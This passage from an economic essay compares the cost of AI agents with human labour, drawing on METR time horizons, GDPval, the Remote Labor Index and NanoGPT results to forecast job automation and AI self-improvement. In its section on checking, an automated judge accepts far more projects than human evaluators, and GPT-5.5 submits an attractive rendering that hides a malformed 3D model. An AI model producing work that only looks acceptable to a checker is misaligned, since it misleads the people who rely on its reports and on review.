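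To draw its chart, METR ran each model once with a fixed token budget. To find the horizon at a lower budget, it counted every run that hadn't finished within that budget as a failure. The 50% horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths, so it also depends on tasks much longer than the horizon. In METR's updated data, GPT-5's horizon eventually reaches about 3.5 hours as the budget grows. Above $10, most of the increase comes from a few expensive successes on tasks of four to 16 hours, which raise the whole curve. The extra money makes little difference on two-hour tasks, because GPT-5 either finishes most of them for much less or fails them anyway.

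Ord's hourly cost therefore divides the cost of a long task by the length of a shorter one. In the reanalysis's example, the budget is high enough for a four-hour task, but the horizon is only 1.6 hours. This alone would inflate the hourly cost by a factor of 2.5. The rest of the gap between Ord's figure and typical costs must arise because the budget has to cover the most expensive runs that count, while a typical run costs far less. Across the models in the reanalysis, a simplified version of Ord's method gives $5 to $59 an hour, which is 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies so much between models could easily create or hide a trend.

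This objection is convincing. An employer who sets a limit of $10 a task pays only $1.29 if the agent finishes the task for $1.29. Ord's figures measure how high a uniform limit must be for the agent to reach its full published horizon, not what the employer pays for each task.

### Paying for failures

The 3% figure counts only successful runs, but a buyer also pays for failures. If the agent has a 50% chance of success and the buyer retries until it succeeds, each success comes with one failure on average. The ratio is then 6% if a failure costs as much as a success, and 33% if it costs ten times as much. When the reanalysis includes failed runs, the median ratio rises for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive. It hardly changes for most other models, and there is still no upward trend.

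Retrying gets expensive quickly on tasks beyond the horizon. In a simple model that Ord proposed in an earlier essay, which Tremlett and Ord summarise, an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. The chance of success on a task of length L is then 2^(−L/T), where T is the 50% horizon, and the average number of attempts needed is 2^(L/T). If each attempt has a cost ratio of r, then

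cost ratio per success = r · 2^(L/T)

With r at 3%, the agent and the person cost the same when the task length L is about five times the agent's horizon T. Making the agent ten times cheaper raises that break-even length to only 8.4 times T, while making the horizon ten times longer raises it tenfold. In this model, the range of tasks that an agent can do more cheaply than a person depends much more on its horizon than on its price.

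The calculation assumes that recognising a correct result costs nothing. If a person has to check every attempt, and each check takes 5% of the time the task would take, the break-even point drops from five horizons to 3.6. Repeated attempts are also less useful when an agent fails the same task every time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. In a reanalysis that Ord finds fairly convincing, however, Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. If so, agents are more likely to complete very long tasks than the formula implies.

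### Token limits and prices

METR's spending limits keep very expensive successes out of the data. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, METR's David Rein said the limit was something like 8 million tokens a task. At $9 per million, the average of the input and output prices Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a run can cost at most $72. That is 60% of the human cost of a one-hour task but only 7.5% of the cost of an eight-hour one. METR would therefore record a failure for an agent that needed $300 to do the eight-hour task. The ratios on long tasks are low partly because of this limit.

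The reanalysis's main claim still holds, because METR measured its published horizons under the same kind of limit. A buyer can mostly afford those horizons, and any gain from spending more would add to them. But we can't tell from the data what the true peak would cost. Work that takes far more computing than METR allows, as o3's costlier run on ARC-AGI did, could still have a high and rising cost relative to human labor.

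The prices in the reanalysis are rough. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for each run, so the calculation assumes equal amounts of input and output, which are priced differently. This assumption worked reasonably well on the few tasks for which METR had recorded the exact cost. OpenRouter's prices can also differ from the developer's own. For example, it listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's price. Overpricing an older model makes earlier agents look more expensive, which could hide a rise in the ratio. But to hide a large rise, the errors would have to be many times bigger than this twofold one, and they would have to overstate the cost of old models or understate the cost of new ones.

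Rein noted that a calculation at full prices may instead overstate the cost. Agents repeatedly send the same text to a model, and most developers charge less for text that their systems have stored from an earlier step.

### The human side of the ratio

Errors in the human times matter as much as errors in token prices. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The same error in the human costs would put the 3% ratio anywhere between 1.3% and 7%, which is still far below the cost of a person.

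Two specific biases affect the cost ratio in opposite directions. METR's task lengths leave out failed human attempts, although an employer pays for those too. When ErnestScribbler accounted for those failures, horizons rose by 28–47%, and longer human times would reduce the cost ratio by a similar factor. However, METR compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or an outside contractor who lacks background knowledge. An experienced employee may need much less time for the same task, which would raise the ratio.

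The results also come from tasks that are mostly technical, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR's agents did worse on messier ones. METR (2026) adds that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. The data don't show what an agent costs when it has to ask colleagues questions and wait for answers.

The 3% ratio in software doesn't represent the whole economy, because wages are much lower in many other jobs and the same computing bill is a larger share of them. The $3.60 that is 3% of an engineer's hourly cost would be 36% of a $10 wage. Estimates for office work on a computer, such as filling in forms, also suggest higher ratios. *Agent经济学拐点*, an August 2026 article by 赵 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports estimates by Fabrizio Serafini, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z. He puts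 an agent at $6 to $8 an hour, which is 60% to 80% of the roughly $10 for an outsourced worker in India and 13% to 27% of the $30 to $45 for an office worker in the United States. These numbers come from an investor in AI companies, and they appear to count the hours that the agent runs. If the agent works faster than a person, the true ratios are lower.

### What is left of the predicted lag

METR's experience up to early 2026 supports the reanalysis on the level of costs. Rein said that even on the longer tasks, running an agent was at least ten times cheaper than paying a qualified person. He didn't have exact figures, but said costs were low enough not to be METR's main concern.

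For software tasks of up to several hours, agents were much cheaper than people, and there is no good evidence that the ratio of agent cost to human cost was rising. An employer who wanted to use an agent at its published horizon did not have to wait for prices to fall. The growing lag that Ord predicted has not appeared for those tasks.

Agents could still become more expensive relative to people on longer tasks. The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report is far longer than GPT-5's, which was a few hours. A person would charge $3,240 for a 27-hour task at $120 an hour, so an agent could use a great deal of computing and still be cheaper. But Rein expected very long tasks to become expensive as models got better at using extra computing, and he thought it would then be very important to measure cost and success together. In February 2026, Ord wrote that METR's horizons might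 keep rising partly because of higher spending, and that a test that gives little weight to cost would barely show the problem. He expected progress to slow appreciably only from 2027.

A capability that is too expensive to use when it first appears may soon become affordable. Epoch AI notes that Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how much less later models cost for the same work. On FrontierMath, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. At the faster rate of tenfold a year, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI warns that the decline may slow, because very small models may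 never become good general agents and cheap copies of larger models tend to be less reliable outside tests.

The lag would grow only if each new capability started out more expensive, relative to a person, than the one before. If prices fall tenfold each year, a capability that starts at 10 times the cost of a person takes one year to match that cost, and one that starts at 100 times takes two years. On METR's tasks, the AI's cost is 3% of a person's, so there is no lag.

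## Which curve should forecasts of job automation use?

A forecast of job automation should usually use affordable capability, with the budget set as a share of the wage. That budget has to cover inference, paying somebody to check the result, and redoing the work when the agent fails. On METR's software tasks, a successful run costs only about 3% of what a person would charge, so the price of running the model rarely determines whether an employer can use it. The costs of checking and redoing work depend mostly on how often the agent succeeds.

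### The break-even rule

Let *a* be the inference cost of one attempt, *v* the cost of checking the result, *p* the chance that the result is good enough to use, and *w* the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose the checker always recognises a bad result, and a person then does the task from scratch. The employer pays *a* + *v* every time and also pays *w* whenever the agent fails, so the average cost is

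a + v + (1 − p)w

This is less than w when

a + v < pw

An attempt therefore pays when it costs less than the human work it saves on average.

The employer could instead run the agent again after each failure. If every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, at a cost of (a + v)/p. That is less than w under the same condition as before. An employer who allows n attempts and then calls in a person pays an average between (a + v)/p and w, so the same condition applies.

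Suppose a task costs $300 when a person does it and $9 when an agent attempts it, and checking the agent's work costs $75. Each attempt then costs $84 with its check. If the agent succeeds half the time, each attempt saves an average of $150 of human work, which is more than it costs. The task costs an average of $234 if a person takes over after one failure, and $168 if the agent retries until it succeeds. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, each attempt saves an average of only $75, so the employer loses an average of $9 per attempt. The break-even success rate is 84/300, or 28%.

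Cheaper inference barely lowers that threshold. A tenfold fall in price, which takes about a year on recent trends, lowers it from 28% to 25.3%, and free inference would lower it to 25%. For the employer who retries an agent with a 50% success rate, the tenfold fall reduces the cost from $168 to about $152, while raising the success rate to 75% at the old price reduces it to $112.

Price matters much more when checking is nearly free, as it is for software with good automatic tests or mathematics with computer-checked proofs. If *v* is zero, the $9 attempt pays for itself at any success rate above 3%, and a tenfold fall in price lowers that threshold to 0.3%.

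More spending on inference can also raise the success rate. If an employer hands failures to a person, each extra percentage point on a $300 task saves $3 of human work on average, so the employer should keep spending until the next point costs more than $3. For well-paid work, this can justify spending far along the cost-performance curve, where affordable capability may be close to the peak. But the last 12 points of o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 cost about $380 each, which would make sense only for tasks that cost more than about $38,000 when a person does them.

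### Professional tasks

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made this calculation for real office work. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own jobs in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Having a person do a task cost $361 on average, and reviewing an AI's attempt cost $86, so an AI had to win about 24% of the comparisons to break even.

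The table shows the human cost divided by the cost with AI. A figure below 1 means that using the AI loses money.

| Model | Win rate | Inference only | One try, then a person | Retry until success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, but using it saved only a modest amount after the cost of review. GPT-4o was about 11 times cheaper, but using it still lost money because its work was too rarely good enough to justify the cost of reviewing it. Retrying increased the loss.

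GDPval's win rate is a strict standard, because it leaves out work that was usable but weaker than the professional's. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing work, they most often rated it acceptable but subpar. An employer who needs only adequate work would see a higher success rate. But experts rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, and the calculation doesn't include the damage from such mistakes. GPT-5 also did worse when the instructions left out context that an employee would have to find.

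In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models on the same 220 tasks. They valued each output at the expert's time multiplied by the median wage if it matched or beat the expert's work, and at zero otherwise. The best model, GLM 5.2, produced work worth about $74 per task at a running cost of about $2. The $74 is an average of *pw*, so by the break-even rule GLM 5.2 pays across the whole set only if a check costs less than about $72, whereas the average review in GDPval cost $86.

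The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Zeinali and colleagues weighted occupations by their share of the economy and used an AI judge, which agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. Even so, an employer could spend $2 on inference, save $74 of labour and still lose money because of the cost of review. Using the model only for tasks it does well, or checking its work less thoroughly, would improve the financial result.

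Employees who already use AI are also harder to replace. Experts using AI took about 23% less time than experts working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work about half as often. The net value of replacing them with GLM 5.2 was 70% lower, or about $22 a task before any checking.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators decide whether a client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reports that the best agents succeeded on less than 3% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

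Inference costs matter for this work. The median project is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which runs the index with the Center. At a 15.8% success rate, an attempt on a $200 project saves about $32 on average, so attempts that cost more than that lose money even if checking is free. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. It set the limit high enough that most runs would finish below it, so the average cost was lower, but the Center does not report that average.

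Larger projects justify spending more on each attempt. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page puts the total value of the projects at more than $140,000, or about $580 each on average. If success is equally likely on expensive and cheap projects, an attempt at that value saves about $92 on average. Price matters more here than on METR's tasks, partly because the human work costs only about $20 an hour and partly because the agents fail so often.

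Using another AI to check the work might cost an employer less, but the AI can accept many projects that humans would reject. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to agree with human evaluators about earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted only 6.3%. Even if the judge accepted every good project, about two thirds of the projects it accepted would be bad. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a checker would have to open the 3D file to see that the actual model was malformed.

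Both benchmarks measure tasks, not whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on them to correlate with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to show that AI can do a profession from end to end. Demand can also change as the tools improve. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. A forecast that simply subtracts automated tasks from employment would leave out such changes in demand.

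### The half-life model

On METR's software tasks, AI agents succeed less often as tasks take people longer, and how quickly their success rate falls determines how long a task can be before using an agent is no longer worth the cost. The Remote Labor Index shows no such decline on projects that take people longer.

Ord (2025) proposed, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, that agents face a constant risk of failure throughout a task. The 50% time horizon would then be a *half-life*, like that of a radioactive element, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. Such a risk would arise if a task were a chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task.

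The break-even rule then gives a maximum length. If inference costs a share *r* of the human cost and checking costs a share *c*, an agent with half-life T pays on tasks shorter than

T · log₂(1/(r + c))

In the earlier example, *r* is 3% and *c* is 25%, so the limit is 1.84 half-lives. If inference were free, the limit would rise only to 2 half-lives.

Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, used the half-life model to estimate what agents cost on long tasks. Stakenborg assumed a five-hour half-life, 80 steps at $0.22 each for every hour of human work, and a person who costs $150 an hour. Inference for one attempt therefore cost at least 12% of the human price, several times the ratio in METR's data. In this model, agents cost about half as much as people on eight-hour tasks but more than people on 16-hour tasks. An 80-hour task needed 65,536 attempts on average and cost $124 million. Stakenborg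 concluded that cheaper inference can't make up for a short half-life, because it reduces the cost of each attempt only in proportion to the price cut, while the number of attempts grows exponentially with task length. Lengthening the half-life from one hour to five cuts the average number of attempts at an eight-hour task from 256 to three.

The exponential growth was already in doubt. Two days before Stakenborg's post, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had withdrawn the assumption of a constant risk because of Hamilton's reanalysis. In Hamilton's curve, the chance of success on a task of length L is

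2^(−(L/T)^k)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. A *k* below 1 represents the falling risk that Hamilton found and also makes success less likely on very short tasks. The values for AI agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. In a comment on Stakenborg's post, Ord pointed to this result and suggested that the cost of human checking might be the real obstacle to repeated attempts.

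Stakenborg published a revised version the next day. It used a *k* of 0.7 and included the cost of a check after every attempt, set at 20% of the time the task would take a person. The original had included only a small cost for oversight.

| Task length | Person | Original estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $600 | $1,000 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $243,000 | $37,000 |
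| 80 hours | $12,000 | $124 million | $476,000 |

Checking makes up 63% of the revised costs. For a week's work, the agent is still too expensive by a factor of about six, instead of 40.

These figures are out of date because time horizons have grown so much. With the 27-hour horizon of the best public models and Stakenborg's other revised assumptions, a 40-hour task takes about 2.5 attempts and costs about $4,700, compared with $6,000 for a person. This supports the claim that reliability matters more than price, but not the claim that agents would stay limited to tasks shorter than a day without a research breakthrough. The calculation applies only to tasks like METR's and assumes that retries are independent.

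### Do retries work?

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that Hamilton's curve doesn't establish that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. The long tasks that an agent completes are then mostly easy ones, so its average success rate falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. The same would happen if agents became more reliable during a task.

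When an agent fails a task, trying again may help the employer if the agent was unlucky, but is a waste if the task is too hard for it. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that in 83% of cases a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

If the agent in the $300 task always succeeds on half of such tasks and never on the other half, the first attempt is still worth making, but a retry after a failure never is, because the agent will fail again. The employer does best to try once and hand failures to a person, which costs $234 on average. Unlimited retries can't bring the cost down to $168 in this case. In general, the employer has to apply the break-even rule again after each failure, using the lower chance of success that the failure implies.

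Models can also fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

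| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The middle column shows that retries fix only some failures, because failures cluster on the same questions. Claude Opus 5.5 fails 8.8% of the time on one try and fails all four tries on 5.8% of questions. If its errors were independent, four tries would almost never all fail. The same clustering raises the figures in the last column. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families, compared with about 70% if its errors were independent.

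The benchmark exaggerates how often models fail at simple work, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model had gotten wrong. Individual human raters also made mistakes. They answered the original question from each family correctly 90.8% of the time, although they worked without calculators or other tools.

Consistency matters most when nobody checks the results. Suppose an undetected error costs *d* dollars, the AI makes such errors at rate *e* and a person at rate *h*. Using the AI without checks pays when

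(e − h)d < w − a

For the $300 task, where inference costs $9 and an error does $30,000 of damage, the AI's error rate can exceed the person's by just under one percentage point. A 50% time horizon doesn't help much in forecasting when AI will reach that standard. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, the half-life model implies 99% success on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, while Hamilton's curve with a *k* of 0.6 implies less than a minute and a half. Ord considers the 99% horizon very uncertain because the available data aren't enough to show which curve is right.

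Buyers can get some of the missing reliability by paying for more inference. Kelly and colleagues found that raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its 16-answer score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual questions the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%, and visual mistakes accounted for about three quarters of all the models' wrong answers. Forecasts should therefore assume much smaller gains from larger inference budgets for visual work than for text work.

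### Token bills above salaries

Landymore collected several reports of heavy spending on inference in April 2026. Some users had token bills above $150,000 a month, and a software engineer in Stockholm thought his employer probably paid more for his use of Claude than for his salary. Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for all of 2026.

As with Nvidia's computing costs, we can't tell from the totals alone whether agents cost more than people for the same work. But the largest bills are hard to justify unless most of the checking is automatic or the agents' work is worth more than the labour it replaces. At $120 an hour, $150,000 buys 1,250 hours of an engineer's work. If agents did that much work in a month, and checking it took a quarter of the time a person would need to do it, the checking would take more than 310 hours, or about two months of full-time work for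 one person.

Some of the spending may also be wasteful. Landymore reports that Meta partly bases its performance reviews on how much AI employees use, and that some tech workers compete over the size of their token bills. Uber's engineers used more AI than the company had planned, but the overrun doesn't show whether the extra work was worth the money. To judge that, a forecaster would need the number of accepted results, the hours spent checking them and the cost of the human work they replaced.

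### Work worth more than a wage

The break-even rule uses a person's wage because a person is the alternative. If nobody can do the task, the limit on spending is the value of the result multiplied by the AI's chance of success. If a solution to a research problem is worth $10 million and an AI has a 1% chance of finding it, an attempt is worth up to $100,000, including the cost of checking the answer. Peak capability is the better guide for such work, since the buyer can afford to spend much more for a small increase in the chance of success.

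The clearest examples come from mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model with helping to solve long-standing mathematical problems, and Kelly and colleagues mention OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A computer can check a formal proof at little cost, so a buyer can afford many failed attempts. These results don't directly replace an employee, because nobody had managed to do the work. A forecast of economic output needs to include them, although a forecast of jobs lost can mostly leave them out.

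Speed can also make an AI worth more than the wages it saves. If each day of delay costs a firm $10,000, an AI that finishes two days sooner is worth $20,000 on top of those wages. But the firm gains that time only if it can check the result quickly. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts. Once the researchers included the time spent reviewing the work and redoing failures, it was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast.

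## Which curve should forecasts of automated AI research use?

AI companies can automate their own research with models that nobody outside the company can buy. How much this speeds up progress depends on which research tasks the best model can do and on how much of that work the company can afford. A forecast therefore needs the curves for both peak and affordable capability. Peak capability matters more while people still have to do a large share of the research, and cost matters more as that share shrinks.

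### What a billion dollars buys

The case for using cost starts from a simple division. Let B be a company's yearly budget for running models on research, c the inference cost of the work that a person does in an hour, and H the hours that a person works in a year. Then

worker-equivalents = B / (c × H)

Suppose the budget is $1 billion and a working year has 2,000 hours. At $150 an hour, roughly the wage of a junior AI researcher, the budget pays for about 3,300 people. If AI does the same work for 3% of the wage, as it does on METR's software tasks, an hour of work costs $4.50 and the budget buys about 111,000 worker-equivalents.

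A worker-equivalent is an amount of work, not a running copy of a model. A copy that does an hour of human work in ten minutes and never stops would do the work of 26 people, so about 4,200 copies would be enough.

If the inference cost of a fixed level of ability falls fivefold a year, $1 billion will buy about 560,000 worker-equivalents of today's quality next year, up from about 111,000 today. A company that always moves to its newest model will still get about 111,000 for $1 billion if the cost ratio stays near 3%, but they will be able to do longer tasks.

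Failures and checking reduce the total. If half of all attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, each useful hour costs $9 and the budget buys 56,000 worker-equivalents. Checking can cost much more. If a researcher spends 15 minutes checking each hour's worth of AI work, that adds $37.50 to the $4.50 inference cost, and the budget buys only about 12,000. Even if inference were free, it would buy only 13,300. The very large numbers therefore apply only to research that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster.

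The $4.50 also comes from list prices. If half of it is profit margin, a laboratory running its own model pays $2.25 and gets twice as many worker-equivalents for the same money. But a laboratory that could sell all its capacity gives up a sale for every hour it uses its chips for internal research, so its real cost is closer to the list price.

An unreleased model has no list price, and outsiders don't know how much AI laboratories budget for running models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence on laboratories' research spending in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and found no data on the share that goes to running models.

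Some research, like some mathematics, is worth far more than the wages of the people who would otherwise do it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms, found changes that cut the time to train one of the company's language models by 1%. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on training would save $10 million from a 1% cut, so it could sensibly spend millions of dollars on a search like that.

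### Agents against people on one problem

METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and human labour buy the same improvement. In July 2026, METR measured it on a problem people had already worked hard on, the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two.

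To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. The contestants estimated that they spent 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled up its estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1%, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. This is probably too low, because it leaves out another 500 hours or so that one contestant spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas.

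Six models then worked alone on the code behind the 78th record, from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two were Claude Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50% to 60% of those gains.

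The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have charged about $3,750 for the improvement Opus 4.8 made. If the agent used its full $10,000, it cost 2.7 times as much as people, whereas on METR's self-contained tasks agents cost 3% as much as people. On this problem, each further dollar spent on an agent produced less improvement, while the cost of human progress stayed roughly constant over a doubling of training speed. The formula for worker-equivalents doesn't account for these diminishing returns, because it assumes that every hour of AI work costs the same and is equally useful.

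Even if an agent beats people on a budget of $1,000, running it twice won't produce results twice as good. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent can reach only apples up to a certain height, and the first copy has already picked the ones a second copy could reach. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, but most were combinations of the same few settings. A more capable model can find ideas that more copies of a weaker one would miss.

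Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because each agent had constant access to 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. If inference is a fifth of the cost of AI research, each $4.50 of inference comes with $18 of experiments, and $1 billion buys about 22,000 worker-equivalents. A tenfold fall in the price of inference would raise that to only about 27,000.

METR concluded that agents working alone had barely affected progress on NanoGPT, but the models it tested are now old. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and developers have released stronger models since.

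METR also didn't test people working with AI, which is how laboratories mostly use it. A researcher who gives the agent only the work it does well should get more done for the same money than either could alone. This isn't certain, since METR cites a 2025 experiment as evidence that people with AI sometimes do worse than people without it. A similar comparison on NanoGPT would be very informative, but METR says it is hard to organise.

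### More copies or better models

Standard economic models of research add up everyone's work, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) rejects this assumption for AI research because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

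Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. Cheaper inference gives the laboratory more AI labour for the automated tasks, but the other tasks still limit the total. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the people could produce alone. Here σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in an economic model built by Epoch AI. If AI can do half the tasks, the limit is about 5.9.

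The table applies Tadepalli's full formula to a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and an inference budget of $1 billion. That budget buys about 111 AI worker-equivalents per researcher if an hour of AI work costs $4.50, and about 11 if it costs $45. The entries show research output as a multiple of what the researchers could produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI work at $45 an hour | AI work at $4.50 an hour | Unlimited AI work |
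| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 12 | 73 | 370 |

Making AI ten times cheaper raises output by only a quarter when AI can do half the tasks, but multiplies it by six when AI can do 90% of them. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90% nearly triples output at the higher price and multiplies it by 13 at the lower one. Forecasts of the early stages of automation therefore depend mostly on what the best models can do, while cost matters much more in forecasts of the later stages.

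The share α is hard to observe. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but Tadepalli notes that the company published only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the remaining human share shrinks, assuming that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Given this assumption and Tadepalli's estimate of how research time is spread over tasks of different lengths, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

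Tadepalli mainly asks whether AI could set off a *software intelligence explosion*, in which progress keeps accelerating without any more chips or people. Improvements get harder to find as research goes on, so the gains from each round must more than offset the added difficulty of the next. In the model this requires two rates of return to exceed one. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. The efficiency return is the number of times the amount of AI labour from a given stock of chips doubles for the same increase in research.

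Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs, and both returns exceeded one in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are too weak. The results are still a good reason to track costs as well as capability records. If capability keeps improving at its past rate, the number of AI researchers that can run on the available chips is more likely than capability to stop an explosion.

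The estimated return for efficiency is so close to one that the choice of data determines whether it falls above or below one. The estimate is the yearly growth of efficiency, 0.92 in natural logarithms, divided by that of research labour, 0.86. The 0.92 combines four estimates. Only one of them measures inference: Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about threefold a year for algorithmic progress on GPQA Diamond. Used alone, that figure would raise the return to 1.36, while the lowest of the four, from a study of training methods, would reduce it to about 0.1.

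Tadepalli's model also treats an AI with better judgement than any person as merely more efficient at exercising judgement. It therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman ideas, one of the main ways peak capability could matter.

### Do experiments limit AI research?

Running copies of an AI model uses chips that are also needed for experiments. AI research needs people or models to think of ideas and write code, and computing power to test them. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can't run more experiments, most of those researchers may have nothing useful to do. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

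Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned the objection into something they could measure. They describe research effort with a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) production function:

F(K, L) = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the computing power for experiments, L is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. The elasticity σ now measures how easily labour can replace experiments. When σ is above one, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is below one, effort reaches a ceiling, however much labour the laboratory adds. When σ is exactly one, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ).

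The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and computing stays the same, with equal weights on the two.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

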